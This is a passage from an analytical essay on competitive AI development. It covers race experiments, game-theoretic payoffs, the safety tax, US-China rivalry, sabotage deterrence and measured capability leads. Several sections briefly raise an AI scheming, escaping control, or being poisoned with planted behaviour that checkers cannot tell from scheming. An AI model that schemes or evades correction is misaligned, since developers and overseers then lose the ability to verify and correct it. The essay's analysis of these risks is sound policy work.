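The evidence about lagging players is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played SAFE, being one step further behind raised the odds of an UNSAFE move by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Falling behind had no such effect among players who had just played UNSAFE, and the estimate points slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment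 before anyone relies on the patterns.

The design also rewards playing UNSAFE just once. If two players both play SAFE for nine rounds, they tie and each gets 59 points. If one of them plays UNSAFE in a single round, that player wins the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. Since half a step could decide the race, it isn't surprising that people played UNSAFE so often. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

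Still, the finding about copying fits one explanation of how two cautious companies might get stuck acting unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies on a computer, two of which copy the opponent's previous move. When two copiers open with the same move, SAFE or UNSAFE, both repeat it for the whole race. Opening with SAFE and then copying did best only in the 90% group.

Copying may matter less when the players are AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has frontier language models play the same game, with more than two companies in some races, and reports that the models' policies are more extreme than people's. This could matter if developers let AIs make strategic decisions before anyone has verified them.

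### When trust would be enough

People often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this description fits only if the risk of disaster is low. At higher risk, the race becomes a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

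The tables below use the post's set-up with illustrative numbers. Winning safely is worth 10, losing to a safe winner is worth −10, disaster is worth −90 to both, and nothing happens if both hold back. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

With a 5% chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
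| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −4.5 by building and −14 by holding back. So A builds in either case, as does B, and both end up worse off than if neither had built. Promising to hold back would change little here unless somebody could enforce the promise.

With a 20% chance of disaster, the race is a stag hunt:

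| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A would not want to build if B held back, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −10. But if B builds, A still does better by building (−18) than by holding back (−26). The outcome is therefore stable whether both hold back or both build.

The game changes from one to the other at the level of risk where building alone stops being worthwhile. That level is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in these tables, and 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

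Even in a stag hunt, A may need to trust B a great deal before holding back. At a 20% risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. At 12%, the game is still a stag hunt, but A has to be about 81% confident that B will hold back. Just above the switching point, A has to be almost certain.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%. B is then playing the first game and will build regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too, because its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't, although it thinks the race is a terrible idea. A would do better to persuade B that the danger is real than to reassure B about A's intentions.

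Commenters on the post questioned the payoffs. One pointed out that people in power may value winning very highly, since a safe superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. They would then accept more risk before preferring to hold back. The post also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI could cause one too, both sides would have more reason to hold back, and at high enough risk each would do so even if the other didn't.

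### What safety costs

Competitive pressure on developers also depends on the *safety tax*, the extra time, money or lost capability involved in building a system safely. A low tax weakens the pressure because a developer gains less by skipping precautions. If safety adds a year to a project, a company that skips it can overtake any rival less than a year ahead, but if it adds two weeks, skipping it changes the winner only in a very close race.

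The Armstrong model already includes this tax. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that µ reflects how hard it is to develop the AI compared with how hard it is to make it fully safe. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 67% at µ = 1. It drops to 42% if the tax halves, and to 23% if it halves again. In a dead heat, though, the leader takes no precautions, however low the tax. A lower tax helps in this model by making dead heats rarer.

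The tax may rise as AI gets more capable. Suppose a project takes ten months and careful checks add one more, a tax of 10%. Later, AIs can do the project in one month, but the checks still take half a month because people have to understand the results. The delay has halved, but the tax has risen to 50%. A rival that skips the checks now gains half a project's worth of progress each time, instead of a tenth. This could happen during the period when AI is accelerating research and the checks matter most.

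The tax could also fall. Once one developer finds a good way to test for scheming, others can use it without repeating the research. Customers want AIs that do what they ask, so some safety work pays for itself. AIs may also get better at explaining their work to the people checking it. Whether the tax rises or falls overall probably depends on how much of verification still needs human judgement. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which amounts to choosing technologies with a low tax.

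Fudenberg and Koh treat safety as something that advances over time. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that they stay level with the threshold. Starting from level, two equally capable firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if

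effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of AI development, and α − β is how fast both firms' profits grow when both race. The effective hazard is roughly the yearly risk of disaster from racing. Suppose racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed. Pacing then gives 5% growth, so it pays only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 5% a year, which adds up to about 39% over ten years. If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed, the firms give up less growth by pacing, and a risk of 2.5% a year is enough.

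Even then, the firms may not pace. When the risk is in a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and faster safety progress doesn't entirely remove the racing equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for safety progress. The leader could easily mistake its rival's racing for a refusal to cooperate.

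### What the models leave out

In practice, several AI companies sell similar systems at the same time rather than competing for a single prize, so coming second can be very profitable. This should reduce enmity, and Bova and his colleagues show how developers could reduce it further by promising to give away part of any enormous profits.

<br>

Suppose developers promise half the prize to causes they all mostly like, and regard that money going to those causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, an enmity of 1 then falls to about 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.25 raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.45. The promise works only if rivals believe it, and a company that controlled such a powerful AI might be able to break it.

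A race with several winners can still be unsafe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits until a disaster happens, yet racing can be the only equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the push to race into impatience, competition between firms, and the danger each firm's haste creates for others. Sharing the prize weakens the competition, but an impatient developer might hurry even without a competitor.

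The Armstrong model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it accepts for a given gain in speed, which no real developer knows. If one of two equally capable companies thinks that half-finished checks leave a 50% chance of disaster and the other thinks 10%, the second will check less and finish sooner. So the race tends to favour the developer with the lowest estimate of the danger, and that estimate is likely to be too low.

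The chance that an AI is safe also doesn't have to rise at a constant rate as a developer spends more time on safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a curve on which each extra month helps less than the one before. If six months of work gave a 45% chance of safety, 12 months would give about 70% and 24 months about 91%. On that curve, losing the last six months of a two-year plan lowers the chance of safety much less than losing the last six months of a one-year plan. But most of the benefit of verification could come at the end, if a half-finished test for scheming reveals almost nothing.

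Finally, most of these models assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. Otherwise, Magma could wait for a careless rival to fail and would have no safety reason to overtake it. In the experiment with SAFE and UNSAFE moves, only a winner could suffer a setback, so the results can't show how people behave when an opponent's recklessness endangers them too. Even the risk of a shared disaster may not sufficiently restrain a company that counts only its own losses. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and the two economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

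### How experts rate the danger from competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk was competitive dynamics, a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

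The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7% chance if they adopted practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

A catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these numbers don't measure the risk of losing control of AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The fall from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest for any risk, which may mean that the experts consider racing relatively easy to reduce, but each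 of them had to imagine what the countermeasures would be.

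## How rivalry between states shortens the window

The experts in that survey rated competition among companies and among states as a single risk. But a government can make all the companies in its country run the same checks, while nobody has that authority over both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, points out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between countries.

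A government that thinks it is in a race may also decline to restrain its own companies. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Washington could give that assurance by slowing both, but this would probably affect the whole economy. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI will account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output next year.

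States can also do things that companies can't do, or can't do legally. They can order a developer to continue when it wants to stop, and they can threaten force. Their intelligence services can steal a model or sabotage the project building it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American frontier research as vulnerable to both theft and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Magma, the careful developer in the earlier examples, could therefore lose its correction window to a state whose own AI is years behind.

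### How officials come to accept the risk

The pressure on governments starts from the belief that superintelligence would give its owners complete military dominance over everyone else, as Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this would require a jump in capability so sudden that other states could neither match it nor interfere in time. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which is a country's ability to discourage attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation.

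Suppose an American official believes all this. The official then expects that a Chinese victory would leave the United States unable to defend itself, and considers that almost as bad as a disaster. The official also assumes that Chinese officials have reasoned the same way and won't stop. Every month of safety work then looks like a month for China to catch up, so it seems that none of the American lead can be used for safety. The official is comparing a risk of losing control of AI with what looks like the certainty of losing to China.

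The Armstrong model's payoffs, with e again standing for enmity, show how much risk such an official would accept. Let p be the risk of disaster if one's own side wins, and q the risk if the rival wins. An official then prefers winning to losing whenever

1 − p > (1 − e)(1 − q)

If the rival's project carries a 20% risk, an official with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a risk of up to 36% to win. At an enmity of 0.8, the limit is 84%. Rendall and his co-authors quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

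The first belief in this chain is far from certain. According to Rendall and his co-authors, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts think espionage would soon erase any advantage. If they are right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and e should be much lower.

But a belief can change policy even if it isn't true. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how US policy under President Biden came to centre on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. It says a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including Schmidt, appears to have shaped the administration's thinking. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing for human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the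 first atomic bomb.

Officials may also take only one of the two dangers seriously. An official who thinks AI will decide which country dominates, but regards loss of control as science fiction, has a high e and a p close to zero, and so has even more reason to hurry than one who takes both dangers seriously.

### The case for racing

A good argument for racing can acknowledge the danger. Suppose China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and will either be less careful or use it to dominate other countries. If the United States steps aside, the danger remains and Americans lose their say over it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and his co-authors consider this reasonable. Aschenbrenner also thought that a clear lead would let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position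 of strength.

A state can have reason to race even when racing makes a disaster more likely. Suppose American officials value an American victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, and regard a Chinese victory as half as bad as a disaster, so e is 0.5. If the United States holds back and China builds superintelligence with a 20% risk of disaster, the outcome is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to them. If both countries race, haste raises the risk to 30%, but the United States has a 70% chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.7 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.60.

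This holds only if China will build whatever the United States does. If joint restraint is worth 0.9, the United States should hold back once it sees at least a 39% chance that China would do the same. So the argument depends more on what China would do if it weren't being raced, and less on how bad a Chinese victory would be, than advocates of racing tend to suggest.

Rendall and his co-authors have other doubts about Aschenbrenner's version. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They also note that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States.

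### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care most about survival. They conclude that to win the race, a state would have to get past three dangers in turn: war, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power at home.

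The assumptions make war likely because they give China the same reasons to act as the United States. If an American superintelligence would end China's ability to defend itself, China has a motive to attack the project before it is finished. China might limit the attack to data centres and chip factories and use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of full retaliation.

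They accept that the United States could race without much danger of war in three cases: China might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or China might expect to win. They think secrecy is probably impossible for such a large project. The other two cases weaken the argument for racing. If China doesn't realise what is at stake, it isn't racing to superintelligence and the United States has less reason to hurry. If China expects to win, the contest must be close, so an American victory is far from assured and any lead would leave hardly any time to check a successor.

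A state can gain a decisive advantage only if its AI's capabilities grow too fast for rivals to respond. That speed raises the risk of losing control, because the developer's own safety researchers won't have much time either. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it as soon as it escaped control. Concentration of power is a separate problem that can arise even if the AI stays correctable, because whoever controlled the system would gain power at home that democratic checks probably couldn't contain.

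This is a powerful reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it doesn't quite establish that racing is a mistake. A race can be very dangerous and still be better than letting a reckless rival win. Suppose, in the example above, that racing also carries a 20% chance of a war as bad as a disaster. The value of racing falls from about 0.60 to 0.48, which is still better than the 0.40 from holding back if China is certain to build. But the United States should now hold back if it sees even a 15% chance that China would do the same, down from 39% without the risk of war.

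That fits Katzke and Futerman's own conclusion that the situation is a trust dilemma (the stag hunt of the last section) and that states would race only if they thought others would. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Someone who expects a smaller, more gradual advantage can avoid the trap. On that view, China would have less reason to attack and development might be slow enough to control, but the United States would also lose less by coming second. Katzke and Futerman add that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

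### Doubts about the war and the race

Rendall and his co-authors also warn of three risks, but theirs are losing the race, triggering a war and losing control of AI. They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack its rival's project, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over data centres that seem to be doing nothing harmful.

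They don't rule it out, though. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take a similar risk if it could see that the other's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

War could also start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, or not knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of their weapons. A state that feared a sudden first strike might hand more of its decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike, known as the "dead hand". Accidental war seems more plausible than a deliberate attack on data centres, because fear and confusion about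 ordinary military AI would be enough to cause it, even if nobody in government believed in superintelligence.

The paper's most important claim for Magma is that China may not be racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and his co-authors find little sign of such an effort in China's public behaviour, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if the two countries were racing.

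Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argues that if Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence, they wouldn't be so relaxed about America having more advanced AIs while they concentrate on robots and drones. This is some evidence that they don't, but they may look relaxed because they can't get the chips to catch up.

A country doesn't have to aim at superintelligence to close the window for correcting AI. Chinese companies that want only to keep up with American ones could still build an AI that nobody can correct, and how soon they do so would depend largely on how fast the Americans go. Rendall and his co-authors warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. They suggest that the United States share its safety findings instead, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent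 unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries have an interest in such sharing, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI.

### Whether sabotage buys time

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. In 2025 they named this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As *Against racing to AGI* summarises it, if one state makes a bid, its rivals first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and strike the data centres only as a last resort. Since every state expects this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers already deter one another in this way.

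*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this could happen by default, but says it is stable only if each side can both see and damage the other's projects. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage a weapon they fear, but they are weaker evidence about China and the United States, which have large nuclear arsenals and could retaliate on a scale that Germany and Iran could not.

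To stop a secret project, a rival state must notice it in time and then attack it successfully. If each step has a 70% chance of working, the project still succeeds about half the time. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world might accept those odds.

Better security could also make the arrangement less stable. Developers have good reason to protect their models from theft, and many of the same measures also protect against sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A rival would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

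Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises further problems with a related idea, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power if a joint slowdown collapsed. A country that was ahead could move its models and algorithms out of the data centres before the attack. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories, and a few days' hesitation could make the plan fail. Mutual destruction might leave China with a smaller share of the world's computing power than it had before. So China would carry out the threat only if it still believed that a sudden surge in AI capability was too dangerous to allow. Forethought doubts that both governments would keep believing this as leaders and public opinion changed.

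An attack could help or hurt verification. In the running example, Magma needs 12 months to verify its successor and has eight. Suppose each side destroys half of the other's chips, and that this halves the speed of the rival's progress, so the deadline moves from month eight to month 16. Magma's experiments also take twice as long, but its staff need as much time as before to understand the results. If three of the 12 months depend on chips, verification now takes 15 months and Magma finishes in time. If six months do, it takes 18 months and Magma is two months late. Destroying chips therefore helps verification only to the extent that the work depends more on human thought than on computers.

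Covert tampering is worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists model poisoning as one form of sabotage. An attacker corrupts a model, for example through its training data. If Magma's researchers found a hidden fault, they would struggle to tell whether the AI was scheming or an enemy had planted the behaviour. The poisoned AI might also be one of those checking the successor. A government that expected an attack soon would also want its project finished before it came, whatever the safety team thought.

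The threat of sabotage probably lengthens the correction window most when each side believes it and nobody has to carry it out. Magma couldn't safely plan on 12 months of such a standoff, since one misjudged attack could start a war.

### Slowing China by force

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, "Plan A" is a joint slowdown that delays superintelligence by ten years. The project has also written an alternative, "Plan B", in which the United States leads a campaign to slow China down without its consent. The president announces a coalition, which China and Russia refuse to join, and declares that no rival will be allowed to reach superintelligence. The campaign includes sabotage and may destroy the diplomatic relations that Plan A would need.

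Plan B would give Magma more time only if its nearest rival were Chinese. Otherwise, a competitor in California could still end the window in month eight, even if the campaign against China succeeded. The US government would therefore have to slow its own developers too. If it did, and China's progress also slowed, the plan could give Magma the months it needs. But China would have good reason to retaliate, hide its projects and distrust any American warning about safety, even a true one.

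Some people in Washington are already thinking this way. Around the end of August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes on preventing China from reaching human-level AI. Stokes asked the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force would be feasible, and to work out what intelligence it would need to justify using them. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates this by presenting the report as suggesting military strikes.

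### What Washington and Beijing said about slowing down

In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, both governments responded coldly. President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Rendall and his co-authors cite a New York Times report of September 14 in which Trump said that reining in AI took only a smart president. Those remarks come close to the half-belief described earlier, because they show great confidence in what AI can win and little concern about losing control of it.

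The Chinese government dismissed the executives' appeals as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. TechRadar notes that Dario Amodei's essay, which had set off the debate, also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could easily read the essay as a plan for keeping China behind.

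Guo criticised the Americans' motives but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. The calculations above depend most on the probability that it would. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

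## How large leads are, and what makes them grow or shrink

Whether Trump is right to fear that China would quickly catch up depends on how far behind it is now. Published estimates range from almost nothing to about a year. They differ partly because nobody can measure a lead directly, and partly because people use "lead" to mean several different gaps.

### Four kinds of lead

Leads among the top American companies are short. In scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 passed OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, 12 weeks after o3's release. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 four weeks later, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 15 weeks after that. This fits Amodei's estimate that such leads usually last only a few months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a race. By these standards,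 Magma's six-month lead over its nearest rival would be unusually long.

Closed models also have a lead over open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through a service that its operator can monitor or switch off. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, and its developer can't retrain or shut down those copies. Once open-weight models reach a given capability, people can no longer count on being able to correct AI at that level.

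Epoch AI finds that the United States' lead over China looks much like the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, because almost all the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Finally, a company's unreleased models may be well ahead of the ones it sells. This internal lead matters for correction because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and a system could escape human control before it goes on sale. Outsiders might not know how close a rival was to losing control of its system.

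### What the measurements show

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by counting the time since the best American score was no higher than the best Chinese score, treating scores less than one point apart as equal. The lag averaged seven months and peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, then eight months old.

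More recent estimates are similar. NDTV reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about six months behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to those models.

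Other estimates of the gap are a little shorter or longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Firefox maker Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts it at about eight months.

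| Lead | Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top US company over another | 4 to 15 weeks in three cases | April to November 2025 | Epoch AI scores and release dates |
| One top US company over another | Rarely more than a few months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement, in Freedom Bunker |
| Closed over open models | 4 to 7 months | 2026 | UK AI Security Institute tests, in NDTV |
| Closed over open models | 3 to 6 months | September 2026 | Mozilla's estimate, in Tom's Hardware |
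| Closed over open models | About 8 months | August 2026 | Past trends, from the Institute for Progress |
| US over China | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI's index |
| US over China, cyber tasks | About 6 months | 2026 | US and UK assessment of Kimi K3, in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion |
| US over China | 6 to 9 months | June 2026 | Sacks's judgement, in Axios |
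| US over China | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement, in Freedom Bunker |
| Internal over released models | Adds about 2 months to the US lead | 2026 | A personal estimate in ChinaTalk |

These figures agree, but none of them is precise. Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a score of 145.3, with an uncertainty range from 139.8 to 153.2. That range runs from below the score of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December. So a single model's score can't show whether China is four months behind or eight.

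Stanford's AI Index Report suggests a much smaller gap. According to Axios, the report finds that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage. One of its measures is Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two AI answers they prefer. War on the Rocks reports that the gap on Arena fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind the 2.7% figure as 1,503 for the best American model in March 2026 and 1,464 for the best Chinese one.

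If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, a difference of 39 points means that people preferred the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage. But people's preferences are weak evidence of how well a model would do AI research or break into a computer network. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 in November 2026 and the best Chinese one 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Tom's Hardware says the change put Chinese models slightly further behind. Tests of research and hacking ability are more relevant to correcting AI than people's preferences are, so the estimates that put the lead at several months are probably the better guide.

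### Why release dates can mislead

Suppose Magma finishes a model in January but keeps it in-house until May. A rival finishes an equally capable model in July and releases it at once. The rival is six months behind, but their release dates are only two months apart.

ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a similar point in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, saying the gap with the US may actually be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

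The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Under Epoch AI's method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then suddenly shrinks. China can therefore look months closer the day after a release than it did the day before.

Another problem is that Epoch AI measures the lead by how long ago American models had the capabilities Chinese models have now. The lead that matters for the correction window is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also focuses on the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. The backward and forward measures give the same number if progress is steady, but they can be very different if AI speeds up research.

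### Sixteen times the computing power, half the expected lead

The Institute for Progress has tried to explain why China is only about half a year behind with so few chips. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute's calculation gives American companies roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute looked at how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past (measured on Epoch AI's index, according to Heffernan) and concluded that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

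The Institute estimates that Chinese companies win back about 6.5 of the 13 months through *distillation*, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one AI model to produce outputs used to train another. Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026) notes that developers distil their own large models to make smaller ones. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

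Distillation saves so much computing power because companies now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems, such as hard pieces of mathematics, and the training rewards whatever works. Most attempts fail, but all of them use computing power. A competitor that copies the successful answers doesn't have to search for them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies use more than half of their computing power on methods such as reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It also describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

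The Institute used DeepSeek's distillation experiments to calibrate its 6.5-month estimate, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. Nobody has trained the same frontier model with and without American outputs and compared the results. The close match between the Institute's calculation (13 minus 6.5 months) and the observed lag is weak confirmation, because anything else that helped Chinese developers would also shorten the lag. They might, for instance, use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that explanation, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that companies with few chips have no obvious advantage in finding better methods, since they can run fewer experiments.

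Other figures show how uncertain the estimate is. In its August report, the Institute for Progress puts the American computing advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It cites an unnamed industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven months. A tenfold advantage would then give a lead of about 15 months without copying, whereas the 16-fold calculation implies about 11. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would mean that copying shortens the lead by six months at most.

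In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list forms of drafting besides distillation: smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models to do research. They want to know how much of China's capability is homegrown, because that part would keep growing if American progress slowed.

### How far copying can go

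Chinese companies have been copying rivals' AI models on a growing scale. Toner told the senators that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages involving five companies over five months, according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99% fall in the data distillers collect. That could make a large difference, but a 95% cut would still have left nine million of those 180 million messages. ChinaTalk points out that a coding model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A competitor can watch which files the model edits and which tests it runs, check whether the code works, and train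 on the successes. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the earlier report came from a campaign focused on this kind of coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

Copying probably can't put a follower in the lead, though. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese AI to within a few months of the best American models but can't make it equal or superior. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but Zhang Yiming, founder of its Chinese competitor ByteDance, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese press report that Zhang banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly told staff that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

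### Chips and other advantages

Rivals can't easily close a lead in chips by copying. Epoch AI reports that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's American-designed chips, and that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce enough of its own.

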